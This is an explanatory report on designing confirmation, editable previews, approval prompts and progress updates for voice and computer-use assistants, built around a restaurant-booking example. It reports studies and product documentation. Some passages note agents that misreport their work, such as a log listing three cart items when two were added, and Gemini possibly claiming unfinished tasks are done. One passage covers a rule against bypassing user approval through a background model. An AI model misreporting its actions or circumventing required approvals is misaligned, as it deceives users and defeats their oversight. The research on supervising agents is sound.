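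People don't always realize they have left something out. One participant said answers about statistics seemed wrong when the question hadn't specified a period, such as this match or the whole season. The system had made a reasonable assumption but hadn't shown it. Soccer viewers ask hurried questions about a moving scene, so the proportions may differ for errands, but the restaurant request has the same kinds of gaps.

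### What confirmation costs

Designers of spoken dialogue systems distinguish two ways to check understanding aloud. With *explicit confirmation*, the system states what it understood and waits for a yes or no, as in "You want Friday the 18th, is that right?" With *implicit confirmation*, it includes the details in what it says next, as in "Looking for a table on Friday the 18th," and carries on unless the user objects.

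Explicit confirmation takes time. In an experiment reported in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), people took 4.5 seconds on average to hear a phrase of five to ten words, spoken at 200 words per minute, and decide whether it was correct. About two of those seconds were spent deciding. These figures give a rough idea of how long each strategy would take for the restaurant request.

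| Way of checking | What the user hears or sees | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| One explicit question | "A table for four near Central Station on Friday the 18th at seven, and a message to Ana Ruiz. Is that right?" | 9 seconds |
| Five explicit questions | "Four people?" "Near Central Station?" "Friday the 18th?" "At seven in the evening?" "A message to Ana Ruiz?" | 15 seconds |
| Implicit confirmation | "Looking for a table for four near Central Station on Friday the 18th at seven" | 4.5 seconds, during which the search can run |
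| Summary on the screen | "Fri, Dec 18, 7:00 p.m., 4 people, Central Station, Ana Ruiz" | 3 seconds to read, with no spoken time |

Saying the request takes about 6 seconds, less than either form of explicit confirmation. The estimates leave out any delay before the assistant responds to each answer.

Implicit confirmation is quicker when the assistant is right, but the user has to object when it is wrong. Someone who says nothing may agree or may have stopped listening. Objecting also means interrupting, which was awkward with turn-based systems and is easier with full-duplex ones. A summary on the screen is also implicit confirmation, and it has the same weakness if the user is looking elsewhere.

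How much time to spend on confirmation depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two friends arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when the other arrives, he needs less evidence that his friend understood.

A recent framework for evaluating voice agents applies the same principle. *EVA-Bench* (2026) expects an assistant to clear up ambiguity before it changes a record or does anything irreversible, but not before a simple lookup, unless the lookup fails. By that standard, the assistant can start searching for tables near Central Station without asking, as long as the screen shows which station it chose. It should ask which Ana the user means before it sends anything. (Approving the finished message is a separate check, which comes later.)

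### Recognition errors that people don't hear

Reading a request back aloud works only if the listener notices the errors, and people often miss them. Hong and Findlater (2018), in *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction*, ran four studies in which people reviewed recognized text by listening to it. In the first, a lab study, participants missed more than half of the recognition errors. In the later online studies, pauses between words helped. People did worse when the voice sped up to 300 words per minute, and hearing the text again made no difference.

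Even people experienced with synthetic speech seem to miss many dictation errors when they check by listening. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 blind screen reader users with 12 sighted people. Participants dictated short messages to an iPhone with a blank screen, heard the result once and reported any mistakes. The blind participants identified 42% of the errors and the sighted participants 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On longer messages, the rate across both groups fell to 25%.

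Participants were mostly unaware of how many errors they missed. In more than 96% of the short-message trials, they said they were certain or very certain that they had found every error. So a user's "yes" after a spoken confirmation is weak evidence that the details are right, even when the user is sincere and paying attention.

Some errors were harder to hear than others. Participants identified 65% of wrong proper names, such as "Cara" for "Carol", but only 18% of the cases where the recognizer had inserted extra words. They identified 9 of 31 errors involving homophones, spacing or apostrophes, which were almost inaudible. If a user's contacts include both an Ana and an Anna, a spoken "message to Ana" may sound the same for either, while a written name shows the difference.

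Nowrin and Vertanen tried to make speech recognition errors easier to hear by playing back low-confidence results more slowly. Their 48 participants each read 40 phrases aloud and listened to Google's transcriptions of them. Participants judged correctly whether there was an error 85% of the time when only low-confidence results were slowed, compared with 80% when everything played at normal speed and 76% when everything was slow. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. Across all conditions, participants located 49% of the errors. They found 62% of missing words but only 2% of inserted ones.

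These experiments used recognizers older than the audio models in today's assistants. The iPhone's recognizer got about 4% of words wrong in the 2020 study. Google's recognizer got 15% wrong in Nowrin and Vertanen's experiment, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and deliberately included acronyms and unusual names. Recognition has improved since, and newer models are better at using context to work out an unclear word. But even in 2026, *EVA-Bench* treats mishearing as common for letters, numbers, names and codes, which make up most of a booking.

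If errors occur independently, a fifteen-word request has a 46% chance of containing at least one wrong word at a 4% word error rate, and a 14% chance at a 1% rate. Real errors tend to cluster and many are harmless, so fewer requests would go wrong than this calculation predicts. But better recognition doesn't make people better at spotting the errors that remain. Hong and colleagues suggest it may make them worse, because people become less vigilant when a recognizer is usually right.

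### Checking the words by eye

A transcript should help, since it shows differences in spelling. Nine of the 12 sighted participants in the 2020 study said they reviewed their dictated text only by looking at it. But none of these three papers reports how many errors people catch when they read the text instead of hearing it, so the case for the transcript rests on the poor results for listening and on the errors that sound can't reveal.

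The screen can also mark words that may have been misrecognized, such as a doubtful "eleven", but the marking is imperfect. According to Hong and colleagues, the best automatic methods at the time found about 60% of recognition errors, and about 70% of the words they flagged were wrong. Newer methods may do better, but users could still easily take an unmarked word as correct, so the time, date and recipient should stand out whether or not they are flagged as uncertain.

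Marking doubtful words doesn't help when the recognizer hears "Friday" correctly but the assistant picks the wrong date. So if a small screen has room for only the transcript or the restated request, the restated request is probably the better choice. A summary card that shows "11:00 p.m." exposes a misheard time as well as a transcript would, and it also shows the date. The transcript is still useful for working out where a mistake came from.

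### Pointing instead of describing

Some references are hard to put into words. Oviatt studied interfaces that combine speech with other input, and *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) credits her with showing that each kind of input can supply information the other lacks. Maps were an important test of this idea in the 1990s.

In one map experiment from the middle of that decade, 18 people looked for houses and updated a city map on a tablet. Each person worked by voice alone, by pen alone and with both. With both, they could circle an area and say "open space" instead of describing where it was. A person behind the scenes interpreted what they said and drew, so the results don't depend on the speech recognition of the time.

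| Measure | Voice alone | Voice and pen |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 278 seconds | 249 seconds |
| Content errors per set of tasks | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Hesitations and self-corrections per 100 words | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Sentences describing a location, per person | 17.2 | 6.7 |

The content errors were people's own mistakes, such as asking for a building at the wrong intersection. In almost half of them, the person put something in the wrong place, often by mixing up east and west. Pointing with the pen removed much of the need to describe locations in words. Nearly everyone preferred using voice and pen together, and nobody preferred voice alone.

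People made 31% more content errors on a sparse map, which showed only some of the roads and buildings, than on a fully labeled one. An assistant that shows only its chosen restaurant on an otherwise empty map may therefore make a wrong choice harder to correct. Showing both stations with their names gives the user something to point at. The participants used a pen, which is more precise than a fingertip, so a phone may need larger markers or a short list of places beside the map.

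El Alaoui and colleagues recently extended the idea to movement. Twelve people gave instructions for objects in a 3D castle scene, such as how a door should open. They reported finishing 47% of the tasks with speech alone and 89% when they could also point and demonstrate the movement by hand, a statistically significant difference. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from pointing. Participants decided when a task was finished, and the experiment did not establish that their results were more accurate with gestures.

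The system highlighted the part of the scene it thought the person meant and played a preview of the movement. If it was unsure, it asked a question, and 93% of people's responses to these questions included pointing or another hand movement. This suggests that people will use their hands to answer if they can. When a voice assistant asks "Which station?", the user should be able to tap either of the two stations on the map.

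Some substitutes for pointing work less well. *I see what you mean* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on assembling objects together, in which pointing combined with speech reliably identified the object, while gaze and head direction indicated only the general area. A camera that tracks the user's eyes might show which part of the map they are looking at, but not which of two neighboring restaurants they mean.

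*From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) presents an augmented-reality system that uses speech alone to work out what someone is referring to, then marks the result with a visual overlay. The speaker doesn't have to point, and the overlay shows what the system chose.

### When people see the mistake and leave it

Users may not correct a wrong interpretation even when they can see it. After their study of spoken questions, Lee and colleagues built a soccer viewer for a virtual-reality headset that displays its assumptions. When someone asks about a player, the viewer puts badges over the players they might mean, with a brief reason for each. For a question about a past event, it shows a row of thumbnails from the match and highlights the moment it chose. For statistics, a panel lists the assumptions in one line, such as "Based on: Shots · This Match". For a question about part of the field, the viewer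 shows labeled zones on the grass.

Sixteen people used the viewer both with these cues and with spoken answers only. In some trials, the researchers steered the system toward a plausible but wrong interpretation. With the cues, participants found it easier to tell which player the system meant, rating this 5.94 out of 7 compared with 4.69 for voice alone. They also found it easier to tell which moment it had chosen and what alternatives it had considered. Their ratings for identifying what had gone wrong did not improve significantly.

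Yet participants corrected the system in only 38% of the trials where it displayed a wrong interpretation. The researchers had told them beforehand that it might misunderstand and that they should try to correct it, a reminder people don't get in everyday use.

The true correction rate may be somewhat higher. The researchers counted phrases such as "not that" and "I mean", so they could have missed people who asked again in different words. Some participants may also have left a wrong interpretation uncorrected because it was close enough. The comparison was with voice alone, so the better ratings might partly reflect having something to look at.

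Lee and colleagues think the main obstacle was the effort of correcting the system. Participants could correct it only by speaking, so they had to describe the right player or moment precisely enough for the system to find it. The researchers recommend letting people tap a badge, drag along the timeline or switch the statistic. In the restaurant example, the user could tap the other station and see the pin move, or tap the other Ana.

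They also suggest making correction easiest where a wrong guess does the most damage. People seemed to accept a roughly correct zone on the soccer field, but choosing the wrong player leads to a wrong answer. Similarly, a user might accept a restaurant a street farther from the station than they had in mind, but the assistant has to choose the right person if there are two Anas.

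## Letting the user edit a plan or draft before it takes effect

An editable preview lets users make changes directly on the screen, as most VoCa users wanted. It spares them the effort that seems to have put off the soccer viewers, who could correct the system only by speaking.

### From proposal to action

For the restaurant request, the assistant first fills in a proposal: Trattoria Lucia, Friday, December 18, 7:00 p.m., four people, and a message to Ana Ruiz. The screen shows it as a booking form with a draft message underneath. The user can tap the time and pick half past seven, or say "make it half past seven". Either way, the software changes the stored proposal and redraws the form. The assistant contacts the restaurant only when the user presses "Book and send".

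Changing a proposal by voice is quick but can be ambiguous. If the screen shows a table for four at seven, "make it five" could mean five people or five o'clock. Highlighting the changed field shows the user which meaning the assistant chose. *GenComUI*, the system for giving a robot tasks by voice, did something similar in its diagrams by fading new steps in and deleted steps out. A change by touch is less ambiguous, but the software has to pass it on to the conversational model, or the assistant's spoken replies will still use the old time.

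The parts of a proposal also depend on each other. If the user moves the booking to half past seven, a draft that invites Ana for seven is wrong. The software can correct the time in the draft and highlight the change. If the user has rewritten the message by hand, it is safer to point out the mismatch than to overwrite their words. If the restaurant can only offer eight o'clock, the user's approval no longer covers either the booking or the message, so the assistant has to hold both and make a new proposal.

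### What each kind of preview leaves out

A preview is a selection of facts about an action, so an error can sit in whatever it omits.

| Preview | What the user can change | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Route with movable stops | The places and their order | Whether each place will be open, and whether it has a table |
| Booking form | Restaurant, date, time, number of people | The cancellation fee, and the restaurants the assistant rejected |
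| Message draft | The wording and the recipient | When the message will go out, and from which account |
| List of planned steps | What the agent will do, and in what order | The values it will enter, and what it will do if a step fails |

Of these, only the list of steps works for any task, but it also shows the least detail about the action itself. The step "Book a table at the chosen restaurant" doesn't include the date, so a user who approves it agrees to a booking without seeing which Friday it is for. For a short errand, the form and the draft are better previews than a plan. Plans make more sense for long jobs, where the agent can't know the details until it has started.

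### Approving one thing and running another

A preview protects the user only if the assistant carries out exactly what the user approved. Many agents use a language model to turn the approved description into actions, and the model can make mistakes in that step.

In an experiment reported in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an agent running on GPT-3.5 wrote plans for everyday tasks and then converted each step into an action on a simulated service. The plan was fully correct in 717 cases, but 235 of those, about a third, ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong value, as if it had correctly planned to book a table and then booked it for the wrong day. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but a user who has approved only the plan still can't tell when one is about to happen.

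GenComUI has the same gap. After a participant described the robot's errand, the system went through it one step at a time, highlighting each place on the map as the voice described it. Once the participant confirmed, a language model wrote the robot's JavaScript program from the confirmed description, so the participant had approved a map with arrows but not the program itself. A test mode partly made up for this by letting people watch the robot carry out the errand and then go back to change it. That works for a robot in an office, but a user can't test a message to Ana without sending it.

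A safer design ties the approval to one exact version of the proposal. The software stores the restaurant, date, time, recipient and wording that the user approved, and submits those values without having a model rewrite them. Any later change, by the user or the assistant, cancels the approval. A computer-use agent has to type the values into the restaurant's page instead of submitting them directly, so the software can read the page just before the final click and compare it with what the user approved.

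Building a preview from the page itself matters because the agent's own record may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was ordering a pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it. The cart in the browser held only two, so a preview built from the log would have shown the wrong order.

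### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an experimental agent from Microsoft that takes typed requests and can browse the web, run code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Magentic-UI*, 2025) built it to study how people and agents can share work. Users can edit its plan and separately approve risky actions.

The agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat or have the agent write a new plan. Nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. Once it is running, a filter checks whether each action needs the user's approval. The developers have labeled every type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model checks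 each click and decides whether to ask.

Mozannar and colleagues tested how much human help improves an agent's performance on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. A second language model played the user, commenting on plans and answering requests for help when the agent was stuck. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. With a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question, it completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

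The experiment may support joint planning less strongly than it appears to, because the simulated user did more than comment on plans. It also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so some of the gain may have come from those answers. Unlike the simulated user, a real user booking dinner has no solution plan to consult, though they do know things the agent can't look up, such as which Ana is coming.

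Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. Seven edited plans before they ran, usually to add a preference, and one called joint planning their favorite part of the interface from a safety perspective. But three were disappointed that the agent did not work their later changes into the plan.

Participants wanted to be asked to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Four wanted an option besides approving and refusing, which an editable preview provides.

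### When editing makes things worse

He et al. ran a larger test, with less encouraging results. Their 248 participants supervised an agent through six tasks, including currency exchange, a credit card payment, an alarm and a holiday itinerary. Only some could edit the agent's plan before it ran. Separately, some could check and change each action as it came up, while for the rest, the agent ran without stopping.

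Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Their trust matched the plan's quality about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Most of the drop came from edits to plans that had nothing wrong with them. For the alarm task, the agent's original plan was perfect and led to the right result in 89% to 95% of cases, but only 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

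Editing did help with the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into a single step. The software could run only one action per step, so one transaction never happened and every unedited run failed. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but only 11% to 20% of those who couldn't edit the plan distrusted it, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it got the right result.

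Across the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 21% of the people who couldn't edit the plans expressed distrust. Those figures make people look more gullible than they were. In the credit card task, the agent got the right result in more than 70% of cases despite the flaw in its plan, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task gives a better estimate of gullibility because its plan was certain to fail.

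Checking individual actions worked better in one case, where the plan for the holiday was fine but the agent usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was right 3% to 6% of the time when nobody checked the agent's actions, and still only 22% to 23% of the time when participants did. Seeing the actual itinerary let people compare it with the request, as a filled-in booking form does.

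These participants were crowdworkers handling somebody else's errands, using long, typed plans and an old model. People probably know their own dinner plans better, and a form with five fields is easier to check than a plan with a dozen steps. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that letting people edit can only help. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

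### When to ask

Asking for approval takes time even when the proposed action is right, so an assistant needs a way to decide when to ask. A simple calculation uses four quantities: the chance *p* that the proposed action is right, the harm *C* from a wrong action, the chance *d* that the user catches an error in the preview, and the inconvenience *a* of asking.

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it asks, the user always pays *a*, and only the errors they miss do any damage, so the expected cost is *a* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*C*. Asking is cheaper when

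*d*(1 − *p*)*C* > *a*.

The left side is the expected damage that asking prevents. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time, users catch half of the errors, and looking at a preview takes 15 seconds. Asking then saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than 10 minutes. The figures below are invented, but they show how the answer changes.

| Case | *p* | *d* | *C* in minutes | Damage prevented by asking, in minutes | Decision if asking costs 0.25 minutes |
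|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the restaurant to a list | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.025 | Act and offer undo |
| Booking the table | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Booking with a more reliable assistant | 0.99 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | Act and offer undo |
| Booking with a preview that hides the date | 0.95 | 0.15 | 20 | 0.15 | Asking isn't worth it |
| Messaging one of two Anas, chosen at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | Ask |

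For the preview that hides the date, the calculation assumes a detection rate close to the one He and colleagues found in the currency task. This preview does too little to reduce the expected damage from acting, which is still a full minute per booking, so the assistant should not simply go ahead. It needs a better preview, with the date in large type, or an action that is easier to reverse.

For the two Anas, asking the user to choose between them works better than asking for approval. A user can easily say yes to "Send this to Ana Ruiz?" without checking, whereas "Which Ana?" with two photos requires a choice. This brings *d* close to 1 for about the same effort.

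An undo button lowers *C*, but only for users who notice the mistake. Suppose canceling a wrong booking takes one minute, while turning up on the wrong Friday wastes an hour. If 90% of users spot the error in time, a wrong booking wastes about 7 minutes on average, and the assistant can go ahead. If only 80% do, it wastes nearly 13 minutes, and the assistant should ask first. Acting first with an undo button therefore still depends on the user noticing something on the screen, but after the assistant acts instead of before.

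The formula also assumes that people never spoil a correct action, but in the alarm task they sometimes did. If *h* is the chance that a user turns a correct action into a wrong one, asking also adds an expected loss of *hpC*. With the figures for the table booking, an *h* of just 2.6% would cancel the benefit of asking. A preview should therefore make it hard to change something by accident, for example by marking edited fields and keeping the original value easy to restore.

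This approach goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, which describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted help, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking, and acting. It did nothing when the probability was low, acted when it was high, and asked in between. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) treats who decides what and when, the question Horvitz worked on, as one of the defining properties of today's agents.

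LookOut, however, had to infer whether the person wanted a meeting scheduled at all. Someone who has asked for a table wants one, so the uncertainty is about the details. Horvitz also assumed that how disruptive an interruption is depends on what the person is doing. A 15-second preview is much more disruptive to someone crossing a road than to someone sitting on a sofa.

The harm a mistake would do is the hardest quantity for an assistant to estimate. The harm from sending an invitation to the wrong person is hard to measure in lost minutes, and the assistant may not know that a restaurant charges for late cancellations. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) points out that a banking site needs different approvals from a news article, and argues that website operators should help set them because agent companies can't work out such requirements from outside. A restaurant could, for instance,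 mark its booking button as carrying a fee.

### Approving out of habit

Users are probably less likely to catch an error when they see many prompts and nearly all of them are fine. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts.

That figure could reflect a good agent or inattentive users, and telling them apart requires knowing which of the approved actions were wrong. If people refuse only wrong actions, the share they refuse is *d*(1 − *p*), here 7%. This would fit an agent that is right 93% of the time with users who catch every error, or one that is right 86% of the time with users who catch half. Programmers also see far more prompts in a day than someone booking a restaurant, so the rate may not carry over.

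People can also approve plans with little scrutiny before they have formed a habit of doing so. One participant in the study by He and colleagues found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". A participant in the Magentic-UI study, who was new to the system, was lenient about plans because they didn't clearly understand how it worked. Both had been using the software for about an hour or less.

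Prompts about trivial actions take up time and can also make an important prompt, such as the one about the booking, less useful. If having to approve every cart and search wears users down until they catch a quarter of errors instead of half, the smallest mistake worth asking about in the calculation above doubles from 10 minutes to 20. Shome and colleagues, who watched 31 newcomers use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, list overwhelming amounts of communication among the main barriers to using them.

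The assistant can interrupt the user less often by grouping its questions. Showing the booking and the message on a single screen takes one interruption, and two people in the Magentic-UI study said they preferred to get several questions together. The screen should put the uncertain parts first. If the user said "Friday" and the assistant supplied "December 18", the date should be more prominent than the number of people, which the user stated explicitly. The user can also give permission in advance, such as "book anything under forty euros a head", which reduces the number of approvals needed as long as the assistant stops at the limit.

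### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, partly because its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

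Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle in OpenAI's Model Spec, with clearer guidance on authorization. This means a user can explicitly override it, for example by telling the assistant to go ahead without checking. The principle used to be root-level, the highest kind, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* regrets the demotion. A related rule is still root-level, and under it models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test.

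In one of the Spec's examples, a user tells the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby if it costs less than $20. The model has access to an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. It should find a restaurant, then ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it orders. It should not order without mentioning the allergy, nor should it add the note without asking, because the user never told it about the allergy. The user had authorized the purchase in advance, but a mistake could cause an allergic reaction, so a short question is worth the interruption.

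Other examples limit when the model should ask. If a user has told it to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and then requests a chocolate cake, the model asks once, then orders the cake. If the user requests cupcakes for a child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, which it may not exceed even if doing so would serve the user. If a user has authorized it to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000, the bank details may still require it to stop.

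In these examples, the preview shows the limits instead of the action. The user approves a budget and a deadline, and the model handles the individual bookings. This avoids many approval prompts, but the limits cover almost nothing besides cost and timing. A flight to the wrong London airport could cost well under $4,000, so the budget wouldn't prevent the mistake.

The Spec also tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating. In voice assistants like GPT-Live, where a background model does the work, the conversational model shouldn't bypass a required user approval by having the background model send the message. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, so an application still needs its own lock on the "Book and send" button.

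### Booking through Google Maps

Ask Maps, the AI chat in Google Maps, already does some of this. Since November 16, 2026, people in the US have been able to ask it for beauty, pet care, car repair and home repair appointments. It searches online and can phone local businesses. Google's *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* gives the example "Find me a 4 p.m. nail appointment near me", which brings up open slots at several businesses.

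Ask Maps gives the user two chances to correct a booking request. In Google's demonstration, it confirms the service, location and preferred time before checking availability, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*. Confirming first is sensible because a wrong location would mean pointless phone calls to people at work. The user then picks from the available slots, which takes a little more thought than approving a single proposal. A slot on the wrong day is also easier to spot next to others on the right one.

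It is less clear whether the user or the assistant makes the final booking. *Google Maps' chatbot can find appointments and call to book them* (Holt, 2026) describes calls that complete the appointment, while Google's announcement mentions only finding slots and calling businesses, so that the user can "decide what to book". The user can review the result before committing if the call only gathers information, but if the call also makes the booking, the last chance to edit comes before it starts, when the preview can't include what the business will say. If a salon has nothing at four, for example, it might offer half past five, and the assistant would need either permission to accept a range of times or a way to come back and ask.

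Ask Maps previews an itinerary as a route. Each stop has a numbered pin, and the user can add a lunch spot or change the schedule on the way. These edits change nothing outside the app, so they don't need approval. Ask Maps is stricter when other people will see the result. Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food* reported in August that when users suggest a correction to a business's opening hours, Ask Maps asks them to confirm it before submitting it.

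Ask Maps can fill a shopping cart for a food order, but the user pays on the platform of a partner such as Toast or Square, according to Digital Trends' *Google Maps is getting dangerously good at planning your day*. Leaving the app adds a step, but it helps the user supervise the assistant. The checkout page comes from the company that will process the order, so the user approves the actual cart rather than the assistant's description of it.

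## Showing progress while the assistant works

After the user presses "Book and send", the assistant opens the restaurant's page, enters the details, waits for a confirmation and messages Ana. This could take ten seconds or ten minutes, and other jobs take hours. Designers have to decide how often the assistant reports its progress, in how much detail, and whether by voice, on the screen or both.

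The simplest progress signal is a filler phrase such as "one moment". *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes an open voice model that lets developers write a fixed filler for each tool, long enough to cover the tool's usual delay. Like an avatar's nod, a filler gives no information about the task.

A specific update, such as "Trattoria Lucia has a table on Friday the 18th at seven", gives the user something to check. It can also mislead if it reports something the assistant hasn't done yet. Alibaba trained the voice model in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) to announce that work is starting but never to claim success early. The training penalizes premature promises, repeated filler and unnecessary internal details.

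OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-Live recommends an update when a step finishes, a delay matters or the user has to answer a question. Developers can have the voice model speak the update or give it the update silently in case the user asks. One silent update in the guide reads "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." The second sentence is worth showing on the screen too, since a user who knows only that the assistant is checking Thursday might assume the appointment is booked.

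A progress percentage is reliable only if the software knows how much work there is. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) found that programming tools often have this information, but the software running the agent turns their progress bars off. When an assistant checks restaurant websites, which are unlikely to provide a percentage, "two of five restaurants checked" is better than "40%". For jobs with several steps, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a numbered list with check marks and, where possible, a time estimate given as a range.

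### Updates or silence during a short wait

*What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compared updates during a task with silence until the end. The 45 participants, recruited through a car company, sat in a car mock-up that had a speaker and used a tablet as its center display. Each did eight tasks, four with updates and four without. For half of the tasks, they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

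The shorter task, planning a route to work with a stop at McDonald's, took 26 seconds and three steps. In the longer one, which took 45 seconds and six steps, the assistant had to find a Mr. Bergheim in the contacts, get his address from an email, check the battery and add a charging stop.

In the silent version, participants heard a click and saw "I am planning" on the display. Nothing else happened until the final answer began, 18 seconds into the shorter task and 33 seconds into the longer one. In the other version, the assistant spoke and displayed an update every five seconds, then gave a shorter final answer so that both versions finished at the same time.

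Updates improved all four of the study's measures. The effect size was 1.01 for perceived speed, 0.54 for user experience, 0.38 for trust and −0.26 for task load (negative means less load). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On the seven-point scales, speed ratings rose by about 1.2 points and trust by about 0.3. People rated the 45-second task with updates as faster than the 26-second task in silence (4.97 compared with 4.10).

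Kirmayr and colleagues expected updates to increase task load because they interrupt more often. Instead, load fell slightly, mainly because people were less frustrated. Mental demand did not change significantly. One participant said the information was the same either way, but that "a complete dump is harder to absorb".

The experiment can't show what the screen contributed, because both versions had a voice and a display. Updates on the display alone might have worked equally well. The experiment also had no version with only fillers, although the researchers argue, based on earlier work, that updates need content.

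More importantly for supervision, the assistant followed a fixed script and participants had no errors to catch, so the study measured trust but not whether it was justified. Participants rated the assistant as better at handling risks when it gave updates, even though the task was the same. Updates might therefore also raise trust in an assistant that has made a mistake, such as picking the wrong Mr. Bergheim.

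Progress updates would at least give the user a chance to object. In the longer task, the assistant named the contact about ten seconds in, with most of the work still to come. In the silent version, people heard the name only in the final answer. The study didn't test whether people would use the extra time.

### Working while the agent works

Kirmayr and colleagues expect their findings to hold for tasks of up to about a minute. Over many minutes, constant updates would probably overwhelm people, who by then are likely to be doing something else. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that if people are instead left to check from time to time, nothing guides them on when to look.

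On some Pixel and Galaxy models, Gemini can operate apps in a virtual window, which Google says leaves people free to keep using the phone. A notification shows its progress, and the user can open a live view, take control or stop the task. Gemini is also designed to alert users before sensitive steps such as a purchase, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Google's help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that Gemini may confirm a task is done when it isn't, and calls monitoring the most important protection. But people can't fully monitor a task while using the phone for something else.

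Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, tried to reduce how much watching is necessary. Sidekick doesn't do the work itself. It adds displays to a computer-use agent, and they change with what the user is doing:

- While the agent runs in the background, a small window stays on top of the user's other work. It shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a status color.
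- When the user comes back, Sidekick pauses the agent and replays its actions with narration and matching screenshots. It then color-codes the actions by how recent they are.
- While the user watches live, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click and keystroke on the screen.

An automatic checker sets the status color. Sidekick takes a screenshot before and after each action. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, compares the screenshots and checks whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Sidekick then counts how many actions in a row have failed.

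| Consecutive failed actions | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Green |
| 4 to 6 | Yellow |
| 7 or 8 | Orange |
| 9 or more | Red, and Sidekick pauses the agent |

For example, if a restaurant's calendar didn't open, the window would turn yellow after the fourth failed click, and the agent would stop after the ninth.

### What Sidekick changed

Thirty people did mental arithmetic while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The researchers had the agent enter two wrong scores in each column (seeded errors) to see whether participants would catch them. Participants earned 3 points for each correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for each wrong one. Each arithmetic answer was worth 1 point.

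Participants had two eight-minute sessions with each of four setups: doing both tasks themselves, using the agent with an ordinary chat window, using it with chat plus a small window of text summaries, and using it with Sidekick.

| Average per session | Chat | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
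| Seconds spent monitoring per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with chat, a statistically significant difference. They did not switch tasks or monitor the agent significantly more or less, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from watching the agent more. Even with Sidekick, they still left more than one wrong score per session on average.

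Sidekick's total score was significantly higher than the text window's, but its advantage over chat was only marginally significant (*p* = .079; the usual threshold is .05). Some participants found Sidekick distracting. One said there was too much going on and would have preferred a simple color cue on demand.

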